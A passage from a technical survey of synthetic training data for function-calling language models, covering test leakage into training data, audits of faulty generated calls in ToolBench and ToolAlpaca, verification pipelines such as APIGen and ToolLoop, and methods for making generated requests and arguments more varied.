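Xu and colleagues took all 1,000 tools from the evaluation set of BFCL, then used BFCL as one of their tests. This risks leakage, in which test material gets into the training data and makes a student look better than it is. The leaked material can be the test requests themselves, close paraphrases of them, or only the tools.

In *GENESISFUNC*, the training data and the BFCL test overlap in their tools. GPT-4o grouped BFCL's tools to remove near-duplicates, and people checked the rest. Gemini 2.5 Pro then generated 4,500 dialogues with new requests and argument values to train Qwen3-8B. Xu and colleagues state that they used none of BFCL's test requests or answers. They call BFCL an "in-domain" test and also test on API-Bank and ACEBench, whose tools were not in the original collection.

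New requests for the same function can still be very similar. One of their published training examples asks for the area of a triangle with a base of 15 meters and a height of 8. A test request for that function can hardly be anything but another triangle's area. The student has already been trained to choose the function and fill in its parameters, so only the numbers are new.

In a further experiment, which lets us estimate the effect, Xu and colleagues added ACEBench's tools to the collection, generated new data and retrained the model.

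| Test | Before training | Trained with BFCL's tools | ACEBench's tools added |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 83.20 | 88.55 | 87.89 |
| API-Bank | 55.56 | 64.79 | 65.11 |
| ACEBench | 70.79 | 78.64 | 81.87 |

Training with BFCL's tools raised the scores on the other two tests by 9.2 and 7.9 points, more than the 5.4 points on BFCL itself, so the student learned something that carries over to unfamiliar tools. But adding ACEBench's tools then raised the ACEBench score by another 3.2 points and left the other scores almost unchanged. Familiarity with a test's tools seems to add about three points here. That is slightly more than the 2.7-point lead that Xu and colleagues report on BFCL over ToolACE-8B, an earlier function-calling model, so the overlap alone could explain that lead, but not the 8.6-point lead on API-Bank.

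Developers can reasonably train a student on the tools it will later use, and a travel company that wants an assistant for its own booking system should do so. The score becomes misleading when a developer presents it as evidence of how well the student handles tools in general.

Overlap between training and test requests is more serious, and seeds can multiply it. If a seed closely resembles a test request, every example generated from it may too, and in the GSM8K experiment that could be 999 examples. Comparing the seeds with the test, as Wang, Kordi and colleagues did, is not enough to rule out overlap. BFCL's requests are public, so a generator may have seen them in training and could reproduce one even if no seed resembles it.

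Developers can instead compare the finished training data with the test. *ParaTool* (2026) takes existing requests for the tools in its test and removes any that overlap with the test requests. After noticing that many public datasets contain questions from common tests, Du and colleagues compared texts by meaning, which can catch paraphrases that ROUGE-L would miss.

Filters like these remove only individual requests, so developers have to keep whole functions out of the training data to test how a student model handles new tools.

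## How often are generated calls wrong, and what do checks catch?

Even with good seeds, a generator makes mistakes, and the student learns to reproduce any wrong calls in its examples. The early function-calling datasets had many wrong calls, partly because nobody had checked them systematically. *Quality Matters* (Iskander, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) audited two of these datasets, ToolBench and ToolAlpaca, which ChatGPT had largely written in 2023.

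### Six kinds of fault

The audit used six criteria, three for the request and three for the calls.

| Criterion | Requirement | Example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | The request contains every necessary detail | A user asks about "a famous actor" without naming one |
| Coherence | The parts of the request belong together | A user wants details of all NBA players and a Chuck Norris joke |
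| Solvability | The available tools can fulfill the request | A user wants a new email address, but the tools can only list domains and fetch messages |
| Parameter alignment | Every argument matches the request | A user gives the name of a blog, but the call leaves the name empty |
| Sufficiency | The calls do everything the user asked for | A user wants a video made from fashion images, but the calls fetch an image and some trending videos |
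| Minimality | There are no unnecessary calls | A user wants basketball news, and the calls fetch financial news as well |

Iskander and colleagues also checked ChatGPT's calls for function and parameter names that did not exist, and found none. A program that only compared names with the specifications would therefore have caught no errors.

ToolBench has about 125,000 training examples and ToolAlpaca 4,200, too many for people to read, so Iskander and colleagues had ChatGPT check them. When they asked it whether a request was specific enough, its answers on ToolBench matched human labels only 54% of the time. Agreement rose to 74% when they gave it the more concrete task of extracting each required value from the request and marking any that were missing. To check the arguments, ChatGPT compared the extracted values with those in the call.

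| Share of training examples with this fault | ToolBench | ToolAlpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Request not specific enough | 20.4% | 17.5% |
| Incoherent request | 22.1% | 4.1% |
| Unsolvable request | 18.2% | 12.7% |
| Misaligned parameters | 47.9% | 33.1% |
| Insufficient calls | 33.6% | 13.6% |
| Unnecessary calls | 45.1% | 15.9% |
| At least one of these | 84.0% | 44.8% |

Iskander and colleagues attribute the higher rates in ToolBench to its longer tasks, which can take five calls, and to the unclear documentation of real web services. Misaligned parameters were more common in requests that lacked details, which is consistent with ChatGPT inventing values to fill the gaps. But many ToolBench calls had a wrong value even though the request contained the right one.

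All these rates are automated estimates. To test them, Iskander and colleagues labeled 50 examples from each dataset by hand. ChatGPT's overall judgment of whether an example had a fault matched theirs for 86% of the ToolBench examples and 76% of the ToolAlpaca examples. It was less reliable on individual criteria. When it reported misaligned parameters in ToolBench, it was wrong 37% of the time.

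The published accuracy figures also imply roughly how many faulty examples the human reviewers found. In ToolBench, they found faults in 41 to 44 of the 50 examples, which supports the estimate of 84.0%. In ToolAlpaca, they found faults in 29 of the 50. ChatGPT flagged 35 of those 50, or 70%, but only 44.8% of the full training set, so the sample was probably not typical and the ToolAlpaca estimate is much less certain.

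### Training on the examples that pass

Iskander and colleagues then trained student models on filtered and unfiltered data, using LLaMA 7B for ToolBench and Vicuna 7B, a model derived from LLaMA 7B, for ToolAlpaca. The pass rate is the share of test requests that a student model handled adequately, as judged by ChatGPT.

| Training examples | ToolBench: number | Pass rate | ToolAlpaca: number | Pass rate |
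|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 10,000 | 0.35 | 2,000 | 0.48 |
| Request meets its three criteria | 10,000 | 0.49 | 2,000 | 0.52 |
| All six criteria met | 10,000 | 0.52 | 2,000 | 0.54 |
| All six met, and a high in-context score | 10,000 | 0.54 | 2,000 | 0.55 |
| Original training set | 73,000 | 0.45 | 4,200 | 0.56 |

On ToolBench, training on 10,000 filtered examples worked better than training on 73,000 unfiltered ones, and much better than training on 10,000 chosen at random. Most of the gain over random selection came from removing bad requests. On ToolAlpaca, all the differences are within the margins of error, which are about ten points either way because the test has only 100 requests.

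ToolBench's test requests had similar faults. Iskander and colleagues reviewed 674 of them, discarded more than a third, repaired others by hand, and tested the student models on the remaining 420. However, ChatGPT generated the training data, selected the good examples and graded the student models. Some of the gain may therefore come from the models learning to answer in a way that ChatGPT scores highly.

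### In-context evaluation and the choice of seeds

The "in-context score" in the table comes from a test that needs no definition of quality. Iskander and colleagues put a single training example in a prompt, along with the specifications of ten handwritten functions and seven new requests. The model that they planned to train then wrote calls for the seven requests. The example's score is

S(x) = (1/7) Σᵢ sim(ĉᵢ(x), cᵢ),

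where x is the example, ĉᵢ(x) is the model's answer to request i after seeing x, and cᵢ is the correct answer. The similarity, sim, depends on how many characters one would have to change to turn one answer into the other. A good example shows the model how to write calls, and a bad one confuses it. The test is also cheaper than six separate checks by ChatGPT because it runs on the small student model.

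On ToolBench, training on the 10,000 lowest-scoring examples gave a pass rate of 0.24, compared with 0.35 for random examples and 0.43 for the highest-scoring ones. The scores agreed only partly with the human labels, since some faulty examples worked well in a prompt and some correct ones did not.

This is relevant to seeds because a seed is used in a prompt. A developer could compare candidate seeds by putting each one in the generator's prompt, generating perhaps 50 examples from it, and counting how many are good. Iskander and colleagues instead measured how well a small model answers requests after seeing an example, whereas a seed has to help a generator write new requests as well as answers.

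The seven test requests also limit what the score can measure, because each should be answered with one or more calls. A seed in which the assistant asks for a missing flight date would probably score badly, since it encourages the model to ask questions when it should make calls. A test for choosing seeds would also need incomplete and impossible requests.

### APIGen's three checks

Three months before this audit, Liu and colleagues had published a pipeline that checks every example during generation. APIGen works as follows:

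1. A program draws one or more tools from the library, some seeds of the desired type, such as parallel calls, and a prompt template. The numbers of tools and seeds vary at random. Some templates call for short, plain requests and others for ambiguous or misspelled ones.
2. The generator writes several requests with their calls in one response, which saves money because the instructions and specifications appear only once.
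3. The format check discards output that is not valid JSON, lacks a field, or uses a function or argument that is not in the specifications.
4. The execution check runs the call. It discards the example if the function reports an error or the web service doesn't respond in time.
5. The semantic check has another language model compare the request with the calls and their results. The model rejects the example if the arguments seem wrong, another function would fit better, the number of calls is wrong, or the results have nothing to do with the request.
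6. Examples that pass all three checks join the seed set, so any mistake that gets through can become a model for later examples.

Liu and colleagues tried four generators, aiming for 40,000 examples from each. This table shows how many examples failed each check, as a share of that target.

| Generator | Failed format | Failed execution | Failed semantic check | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 10.8% | 38.7% | 16.1% | 34.4% |
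| Mixtral 8x7B | 8.3% | 30.9% | 19.9% | 38.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 4.2% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 66.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Chat | 2.0% | 8.4% | 5.4% | 84.1% |

(The published counts for Mixtral 8x7B add up to 39,000, so its row falls short of 100%.)

The better generators made far fewer errors of form. But among calls that ran successfully, the semantic check still rejected 6% of those from DeepSeek-V2-Chat and 21% to 34% of those from the other three models. A pipeline without the semantic check would have kept these calls.

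These generators date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones should do better, but raw output still needs checking. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* reports that roughly 20% to 50% of the output was unusable at some stages of its pipeline until its developers tightened the filters. That pipeline is designed to produce unusual requests and values, which probably makes mistakes more likely.

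Human reviews differ on how good the accepted examples are. Liu and colleagues had three people inspect 600 examples from the released APIGen dataset, which comes from the two strongest generators. They found problems in 28, or 4.7%, mostly inaccurate values or too many calls. In *Linguistic and Argument Diversity*, annotators later applied four of Iskander and colleagues' criteria to 100 examples from each of three datasets, without seeing the datasets' names. The average score was 0.80 for APIGen, 0.90 for ToolACE and 0.87 for the paper's own data, so about a fifth of the judgments on APIGen were negative. APIGen probably did worse in this review because the criteria include whether a request is specific and coherent, while the earlier reviewers concentrated on the calls. Between the preprint and the conference version, Liu and colleagues changed their abstract from "ensuring" the data's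 correctness to "improving" it, which is a fairer description.

### What wrong examples cost the student

To test whether the checks helped, Liu and colleagues put the rejected examples back into the training data, separately for those that had failed the semantic check and those that had failed execution. Both kinds lowered the student models' scores on BFCL, and the score fell more for the model with 1.3 billion parameters than for the one with about 7 billion. A shortage of data cannot explain the drop, because adding examples made the training sets larger.

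Yuan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the damage from faulty examples in *AutoDataBench*. They took about 40,000 examples based on APIGen's released data and corrupted some of them at random, changing arguments, function names and specifications, and pairing some requests with the wrong calls. They then trained Qwen2 1.5B on up to 16,000 examples at a time.

| Training data | Test from the same source, with new functions | BFCL, single-turn |
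|---|---|---|
| Random selection from the corrupted data | 70.5 | 55.2 |
| Clean data | 81.7 | 60.2 |
| Corrupted data after repair by language models | 80.8–82.0 | 57.3–59.4 |

Errors may not explain the whole gap between the first two rows, because the clean set was also deduplicated and had a controlled mix of request types. But the loss of 11 points on one test and 5 on the other suggests that wrong calls in the training data lower the student's scores.

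The last row gives the averages for seven leading models that Yuan and colleagues used to repair the data without specifying what was wrong. The models had to write programs and use a small auxiliary model rather than go through the examples one by one. One of the seven, GLM-5.2, identified arguments as the main weakness. It converted numbers stored as text back into numbers but left non-numeric IDs unchanged, even though the specifications were inconsistent about types.

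On the first test, the repaired data did about as well as clean data. But the models could train and test up to 20 times and keep their best version, which gave them an advantage on that test. They had no access to their BFCL scores, and on BFCL the repairs recovered about 40% to 85% of the lost performance. A generator's own errors may be harder to find than inserted ones because they tend to be plausible.

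### A wrong call that passes all three checks

*ToolRM* (2025) collected 1,479 errors from calls written by models. The most common were wrong values (650), followed by wrong function names (403) and the wrong number of calls (245). A format check is sure to catch only 103 of the errors (7%), which are missing required arguments, wrong types or bad output formats. It would also catch any function name that doesn't exist, but not a real function that is wrong for the request.

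Suppose the generator writes this example for the travel assistant:

```json
{
  "query": "I have a meeting in Paris at 8 a.m. on March 3. Find me a flight from Rome.",
  "answer": {"name": "search_flights",
             "arguments": {"from": "Rome", "to": "Paris", "date": "2027-03-03"}}
}
```

The call should search for flights on March 2, because even the first flight on March 3 would land too late.

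**Format.** The function exists, all three required arguments are there, and the date is valid. The example passes.

**Execution.** The booking system returns a list of real flights, the first of which lands at 8:20. The example passes.

To check meaning, the judge reads a request that mentions Rome, Paris and March 3, a call with the same three values, and a list of flights on that route and date. It will reject the example only if it compares the landing time with the meeting time.

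Execution can't detect this kind of error because the booking system never receives the user's request. It can only reveal a mismatch between the call and the software, but it can be stricter about this than a human reader. *TOUMAII* (Pötzsch, Rossgoderer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a call for the price of Bitcoin with the currency "USD", where the specification has "usd". A person would hardly notice the difference, but a case-sensitive service would reject the call. A format check would also miss the error if the specification says only that the currency is a string.

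Running the tools also does little to check examples where the correct answer is to make no call, since there is nothing to run. Liu and colleagues made 8,000 such examples from finished ones by removing either a needed tool or one of its required parameters from the specifications. The removal makes "no call" the correct answer, unless another listed tool can still handle the request.

A judge may also overlook a fault because its instructions don't mention it. In an example that Liu and colleagues published to explain their format, the user asks about the weather in Palo Alto, and the call sets the optional unit to "Celsius" even though the user didn't request it. Someone in California would probably expect Fahrenheit. The call runs and the forecast is relevant, and the published instructions for the judge have no explicit rule against unrequested optional arguments.

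### When the judge makes the same mistake

The share of wrong examples that remain after a semantic check depends on three rates. Let e be the share of wrong examples before the check, m the share of those that the judge misses, and r the share of correct examples that it rejects by mistake. The share of wrong examples among those accepted is then

w = e·m / (e·m + (1 − e)(1 − r)).

Suppose 20% of the examples are wrong and the judge rejects 5% of the correct ones. If it misses 10% of the wrong ones, 2.6% of the accepted examples are wrong. If it misses half, 11.6% are wrong.

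A judge is likely to miss more errors when it resembles the generator. If a model wrongly takes March 3 as the flight date when it writes a call, it will probably make the same mistake when it checks the call. A judge from another model family should share fewer of the generator's errors, although all language models learn from much the same text.

The way a developer phrases the task can also help. In Iskander and colleagues' method, ChatGPT extracts the values from the request before comparing them with the call, so the call is less likely to bias its judgment. This would catch an invented flight date, because the extraction step would mark the date as missing, but it would miss the error in the Paris meeting example, where the date is in the request but means something else.

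Tests of function calling use the same kinds of check, and researchers have compared the tests' results with expert judgments. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts review 496 test results, apparently in the same 89-hour effort that *Forethought* describes.

| Test | Main method of scoring | Experts disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL V4 | Fixed rules and a simulated system | 40 of 200 |
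| τ²-Bench, retail | Database comparison and required phrases | 11 of 112 |
| MCP-Atlas | Language-model judge | 12 of 89 |
| LiveMCPBench | Language-model judge | 29 of 95 |

The tests differ in difficulty and in the models tested, so the table is not a ranking of the methods, but both kinds make mistakes. In one τ²-Bench case, a customer wanted to return two orders and the assistant transferred the conversation to a human without processing the return. The test counted this as a success because the correct outcome was defined as an unchanged database.

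Vaghasiya and colleagues recommend using fixed checks for everything a program can verify and a language model only for the rest. They would not let the model overrule a failed check. Their test works this way, and experts agreed with 401 of its 420 verdicts. In the other 19, the test rejected an answer that the experts accepted.

For training data, such strictness is usually better than leniency, because rejecting a correct example wastes a little money, while accepting a wrong one trains the student model on a mistake. But if a pipeline keeps rejecting the difficult examples, the remaining data will be too easy.

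### ToolLoop: correcting errors instead of discarding them

One solution is to tell the generator what went wrong and let it try again. *ToolLoop* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds each example in three stages. The pipeline chooses the functions, then the generator writes a request that needs exactly those functions, and finally it writes the calls with their arguments.

After each stage, fixed rules check the form and a language model, Qwen-Max, checks the meaning. If either check finds an error, the next prompt includes the failed output and specific feedback. For the travel assistant, the feedback might be that search_flights needs a date and the request has none. The generator can then add "on Friday" to the request. The generator may reject feedback only if it can show that the feedback is mistaken. After three unsuccessful retries, the pipeline discards the example.

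Most corrections happened at the second stage. Of the examples in the final dataset, 18.1% needed at least one retry there, compared with 2.8% at the first stage and 7.0% at the third. Turning a list of functions into a natural request that contains all the necessary values was evidently harder than writing the calls afterward. The pipeline kept 11,024 examples and abandoned only 280, mostly because Qwen-Max repeatedly flagged problems with their meaning.

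Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on different versions of the data and tested it on the single-turn part of BFCL V4, excluding requests that need no function call.

| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 82.1% |
| Generated without feedback | 80.0% |
| Failed examples discarded | 82.6% |
| Failed examples corrected | 86.4% |

Training on data generated without feedback made the student model worse than no training. Discarding the failed examples left it little better than without training, while correcting them added almost four points. Zeng and colleagues attribute this difference to filtering, which tends to keep short requests and simple tools. Discarding failures also left fewer examples to train on, because each version started with the same number of attempts. Each version has only one reported score, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

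The same student scored 83.1% after training on 60,000 APIGen examples, over five times as many. ToolLoop drew some of its functions from BFCL, which could have given it an advantage, but the score fell only to 86.1% when Zeng and colleagues removed the functions that overlap with the test. On ACEBench, the student scored 72.1% after training on ToolLoop's data, compared with 67.0% after training on APIGen's and 64.9% before training. But its score fell from 64% to 60% on one part of that test, choosing tools to suit a user's profile.

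ToolLoop never runs its calls, so it could miss an error like the one with "USD". It also relies on Qwen-Max at every stage. Zeng and colleagues found that the judge's verdicts matched human ones on 94 of 100 examples, but this doesn't show how many wrong examples the judge misses. If eight of the 100 were wrong and the judge's only mistakes were accepting six of those, the verdicts would still match on 94. The risk is greater in a loop than in a simple filter, because the generator keeps revising its output until the judge accepts it. If the judge wrongly treats an argument as required, the loop will add that argument to calls that were correct.

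Developers can also train the student on failed calls, as examples of what not to do. Pötzsch and colleagues had six small models answer requests from an existing dataset and paired each answer that differed from the reference with the correct one. This produced about 4.5 million pairs for preference training. A student with 3 billion parameters, trained on samples of up to 50,000 pairs, improved from 76.5% to 77.6% on BFCL's user-contributed requests but fell from 87.0% to 86.8% on those written by experts. The pipeline compared answers with the reference and did not run them, so some of those marked wrong may have been valid alternatives.

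## Why do generated requests and arguments come out so alike?

Checks on format, execution and meaning evaluate one example at a time, so they would not detect that a dataset already has a thousand requests about the weather in New York. The student model can therefore learn very little from a dataset even if almost all of its examples are correct.

In *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, Greenstein, Amiraz and colleagues found that ten of 20 currency arguments taken from ToolACE's data were "USD". When they asked a language model 20 times for a currency to use with the same functions, it answered "USD" 16 times and a form of Bitcoin three times. When they asked for cities, 18 of the 20 answers were New York, Los Angeles or San Francisco.

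A student trained on such data may default to "USD" even when the request points to another currency. Rare values can also require knowledge that common ones do not. Greenstein and colleagues suspect that a model can turn the names of famous companies into stock symbols, such as "AAPL" for Apple, but fails with less familiar companies. Data full of famous companies would not reveal or correct this weakness.

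### Four kinds of variety

A function-calling dataset can be narrow in one respect and broad in another.

| What varies | Narrow data | Broader data |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Only get_weather | Also flight and hotel functions |
| Call types | Always a single call | Also parallel calls, sequential calls and no call |
| Wording | "What is the weather in Paris tomorrow?" | Also "Should I pack a raincoat for Paris tomorrow?" |
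| Arguments | Paris, London, New York | Also Nairobi, Baku and Reykjavik |

Most pipelines, including ToolACE, have mainly varied the tools and call types. But a travel company with three functions can't get variety by adding tools, so it depends on varied wording and arguments. Wording and arguments need to be measured separately, because a wording filter like Self-Instruct's can reject a request that includes a new city but is otherwise worded like an earlier one.

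### Likely outputs and no memory

When a prompt doesn't specify a currency, a language model gives most of the probability to currencies common in its training text. Training on human preferences usually narrows the choice further. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), people who rate answers tend to favor those to which an untuned model assigns higher probability, even among equally correct answers. Training on their ratings therefore moves a model toward conventional text.

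*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites experiments in which supervised fine-tuning preserved the variety of answers and preference training reduced it. Afterward, all of a model's sampled answers had essentially the same meaning for 40% to 79% of the questions in the TruthfulQA test. This loss of variety is not inevitable, since *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* also found models whose output varied more than the data they were meant to imitate.

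The generator also can't see earlier prompts or their outputs. If it chooses "USD" 80% of the time in the first batch, it will do the same in the hundredth, because nothing in the prompt shows that the dataset already contains hundreds of dollar amounts. Changing the seeds from prompt to prompt helps a little, but a few seeds show very little of what a large dataset contains. Self-Instruct, for example, samples only eight instructions per prompt from a pool of thousands.

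To measure how repetition builds up, Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, had GPT-5 mini write five exam questions in biology and computer science, cleared the conversation, and repeated this 200 times. Of the questions in the last 50 batches, 34% were near-duplicates of questions in the first 50. The figure was 8.4% for creative writing prompts and 4% for ideas about sustainable packaging. Requests for a single function are probably more like the exam questions than the other two tasks, because the function's specification leaves less to invent. This repetition is a different problem from the loss of diversity when models train on other models' output, because the model's weights didn't change.

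### What a higher temperature does

Developers often try to get more variety by raising the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more probable. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives the formula. If the model assigns the probability Q(x) to token x, then at temperature t the probability becomes

Qₜ(x) = Q(x)^(1/t) / Σ Q(x′)^(1/t),

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and higher values make the probabilities more equal. Suppose a model is choosing among four currencies, treated here as single tokens:

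| Currency | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| USD | 90.0% | 66.6% |
| EUR | 8.0% | 19.9% |
| GBP | 1.5% | 8.6% |
| NOK | 0.5% | 5.0% |

Even at temperature 2, two-thirds of the examples would use dollars. Temperature also affects tokens that should not vary. Suppose the model gives a 99% probability to a quotation mark that JSON requires and divides the remaining 1% equally among 100 wrong tokens. At temperature 2, the probability of the quotation mark falls to about 50%, and a function call contains many such tokens.

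Experiments on the effect of temperature have had mixed results. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), temperature noticeably affected only the model from the supervised fine-tuning stage. The similarity score among its stories fell from 99.2 to 76.9 as the temperature rose from 0.2 to 1. Top-p, a setting that excludes the least likely tokens, had no consistent effect. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), conversations between models generally covered the widest range of ideas at intermediate temperatures. At the highest temperature, the text became less coherent, and its unpredictable wording did not produce new ideas.

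By contrast, *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that variety increased with higher temperatures and when the model reasoned in languages other than English. Mixing languages at temperature 1 gave about as much variety as English alone at temperature 2. A developer can therefore expect higher temperatures to help somewhat with some models but not all, and Lingo and Chhajer could not change the temperature of GPT-5 mini.

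### Personas and scenarios

Another common approach is to have the generator write as a particular person, such as a nurse or a retired pilot. Long lists of these personas exist, many with detailed descriptions. *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025) tested whether they produce more varied text. One measure was the compression ratio, the size of a text divided by its compressed size. Repetitive text compresses well, so a higher ratio means less variety. Two sets of persona-based instructions had ratios of 2.84 and 3.20, compared with 2.58 and 2.47 for two sets written by people.

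They then gave two models 100 creative writing tasks with each of 100 personas. They used a detailed and a short version of each persona. One short version was just "a PR manager", without the manager's specialties.

| Prompt | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 2.77 | 2.36 |
| Short persona | 2.71 | 2.30 |
| Detailed persona | 2.71 | 2.27 |
| No persona, with a word limit | 2.57 | 2.29 |

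Personas made the text slightly more varied, but adding detail to them made almost no further difference. Limiting the text's length increased variety more than personas did for Llama and about as much for DeepSeek. Kambhatla and colleagues also found that a persona mattered less when the task was longer and more detailed. Prompts for function calling contain specifications and many rules, so personas may have even less influence on them.

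Even a longer handmade list of personas or scenarios contains only what its designer anticipated, as Asthana, Ion and Collins Thompson (2026) point out in *Beyond Mode Collapse*. They compared real and generated conversations between mathematics tutors and students. The generated conversations based on scenarios from real sessions covered only 67% of the real ones, and 45% of the generated conversations lay far from any real one.

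Their own method first plans the sequence of moves in a conversation, such as a hint followed by a question, and then has a language model write the words. It samples plans in proportion to how well they match patterns in real conversations. The method covered 89% of the real conversations, with 14% outliers. But it learned those patterns from 2,500 labeled conversations, and the developer of a new travel assistant would have no such data.

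### Asking for 20 examples at once

A cheaper way to reduce repetition is to ask for many examples in one prompt, so that the generator has its earlier examples in its context when it writes the next. El-Hajjami and Salinesi (2025), in *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation*, compared asking for one example per prompt with asking for 20. They had GPT-4.1 nano write 500 software requirements (statements of what a program must do) per category, then trained a small classifier, BERT, on them and tested it on real requirements.

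| Task | 1 per prompt | 20 per prompt | 20, with a prompt tuned for diversity | Real training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or not | 32.5 | 76.3 | 71.8 | 68.5 |
| Quality or not | 43.0 | 59.0 | 60.9 | 68.8 |
| Functional or not | 36.5 | 42.5 | 75.0 | 84.5 |
| Type of defect | 41.4 | 52.6 | 44.8 | 37.2 |

These are F1 scores on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over five training runs. Asking for 20 requirements at a time raised the score on every task, by 6 to 43.8 points. The requirements were also less alike. Their average similarity in meaning was 22% to 28% lower, and there was 25% to 28% less repetition of three-word phrases. The two versions used different prompt templates, so some of the improvement may come from the instructions.

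For the fourth column, a model revised the prompt several times to make the examples in each batch as different as possible. The phrasing became more varied on all four tasks, but the classifier got worse on two. El-Hajjami and Salinesi conclude that a prompt should be tuned for usefulness as well as variety.

None of this involved function calls, but the technique is easy to apply to them. APIGen already uses it to save money and probably gains some variety as well. But the generator still retains nothing from one prompt to the next.

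### Dynamic Context Evolution

Lingo and Chhajer's method, Dynamic Context Evolution, gives the generator a memory that lasts from one prompt to the next. Each batch goes through four steps:

1. A program writes a new prompt that lists the ten most recently accepted ideas, five ideas from overcrowded areas, and the number of ideas in each category. It also adds one of four instructions in rotation, such as reversing an assumption behind recent ideas.
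2. The model writes five ideas and estimates how likely another model would be to suggest each one. The program discards ideas with an estimate of 10% or more.
3. The program converts each remaining idea into a vector and rejects it if its cosine similarity to any stored idea exceeds 0.85.
4. It stores the accepted ideas for later prompts.

The share of near-duplicates fell to zero for exam questions, writing prompts and packaging ideas. This is weak evidence for the method, because the study counts near-duplicates with the same measure and threshold that the filter uses. Every version with the filter reached zero, and so did combining three ordinary runs and removing duplicates. When a different model computed the vectors, the method still had no near-duplicates in the packaging data, but ordinary prompting had only 0.8%.

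The changing prompt appeared to add to the filter's effect on packaging ideas, where the full method produced 18 groups of related ideas and the filter alone produced nine. Without the probability estimates, the method still produced 19 groups, so the estimates added little by this measure. The comparison is not very robust, because it rests on single runs and the number of groups depends heavily on the minimum group size. When Lingo and Chhajer allowed groups of three, ordinary prompting produced more groups than their method.

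Claude Haiku 4.5, a more repetitive generator, provides clearer evidence. The pipeline rejected 30.1% of the model's ideas as duplicates when it used the probability estimates and the duplicate filter with a fixed prompt. The changing prompt reduced this to 11.0%, so the model did use the prompt's information about earlier output. That may not work for every task, since stories in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* remained alike despite instructions to avoid earlier ones.

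The method costs about 50 cents per 1,000 ideas, but strict filtering can leave too little data. Lingo and Chhajer trained classifiers to sort the generated exam questions into categories, leaving out categories with fewer than ten questions. Their method left only 197 questions for training, and the classifier scored 1.2%, while one trained on 688 ordinary questions scored 33.2%. Raising the similarity threshold to 0.90 increased the score to 44.9% on five categories, although a classifier trained on ordinary questions scored 83.8% in a test limited to the largest categories. These scores are hard to compare because each classifier was tested on questions from its own dataset, and a repetitive dataset makes the test easier, since some test questions closely resemble training questions.

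A travel assistant with three functions could have the same shortage, because a strict filter for similar meaning may also reject requests that differ only in the city they name.

### Scoring a candidate by what it adds

Greenstein and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing arguments and wording separately. For both, they use a greedy method, which always picks the candidate that helps most at that moment. If E is the existing set and D(E) its diversity, the score of a candidate c is its marginal diversity, the amount of diversity it adds:

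D(c; E) = D(E with c) − D(E).

For arguments, they measure diversity by entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the i-th group of similar values. Entropy is 0 if all values are the same and highest if all groups are equally common. Suppose the existing set is USD, USD, USD and EUR, with an entropy of 0.81. Three candidates would then score as follows:

| Candidate | New set | New entropy | Score |
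|---|---|---|---|
| USD | 4 USD, 1 EUR | 0.72 | −0.09 |
| EUR | 3 USD, 2 EUR | 0.97 | +0.16 |
| NOK | 3 USD, 1 EUR, 1 NOK | 1.37 | +0.56 |

The method picks the Norwegian krone. Once NOK is in the set, a second NOK would add only 0.09, so the next choice will be a currency the set lacks. An invented code such as "QQX" would also have scored 0.56, because entropy measures only how the values are distributed. The method therefore needs a filter to remove invalid candidates.

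The pipeline first groups parameters with similar descriptions, so that the city in a weather function and the destination in a hotel function share one list of used values. It then chooses a function and fills in the call. For each text or number argument, a language model proposes 25 values, and the program randomly picks five as candidates. The other 20 temporarily join the existing set when the program calculates the scores. This gives a less obvious city such as Nairobi a better chance, because New York and London would otherwise look like a perfectly diverse pair at the start.

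After the call is generated, a model writes five versions of the request in each of five rounds, and a judge checks whether they fit the call. The program then ranks the valid versions by how much they add on each of eight measures of vocabulary, sentence structure, length, readability and meaning. It combines these rankings using a formula that rewards a high position on any measure. Before the next round, the model receives the rankings, the judge's objections and advice on what to change.

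### Comparison with ToolACE and APIGen

The final dataset has 1,793 examples. To compare arguments, Greenstein and colleagues took 20 values for each of several kinds of argument in ToolACE and generated new values for the same functions. They did the same with APIGen. If all 20 values were different, their entropy would be log₂ 20, or 4.32.

| Source | Average entropy, ToolACE comparison | Average entropy, APIGen comparison |
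|---|---|---|
| Greedy method | 4.32 | 4.32 |
| Existing dataset | 3.40 | 3.84 |
| Repeated prompting at temperature 1 | 1.85 | 2.35 |

The greedy method maximizes entropy, so its perfect entropy score is expected. A compression-based measure gives better evidence because the method did not optimize for it. On that measure, the method averaged 0.55 in both comparisons, against 0.48 for ToolACE and 0.49 for APIGen. Using a model to swap names and other values in the finished ToolACE examples raised their score only to 0.50.

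The requests were also more varied. The method beat APIGen on each of four measures that it did not optimize. It beat a paraphrased version of ToolACE on three of them and was slightly behind on the fourth. Some differences are small. For example, the chance that two randomly drawn words are the same was 1.0% in the new data, 1.1% in paraphrased ToolACE and 1.4% in APIGen.

The added variety did not make the data clearly less correct. In the blind human review of the three datasets, the data scored above APIGen and slightly below ToolACE, and the margins of error for the latter two overlapped.

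Greenstein and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B separately on each of the three datasets, using the same number of examples each time. They tested the resulting models on the non-live part of BFCL, 1,240 single-turn cases written by experts.

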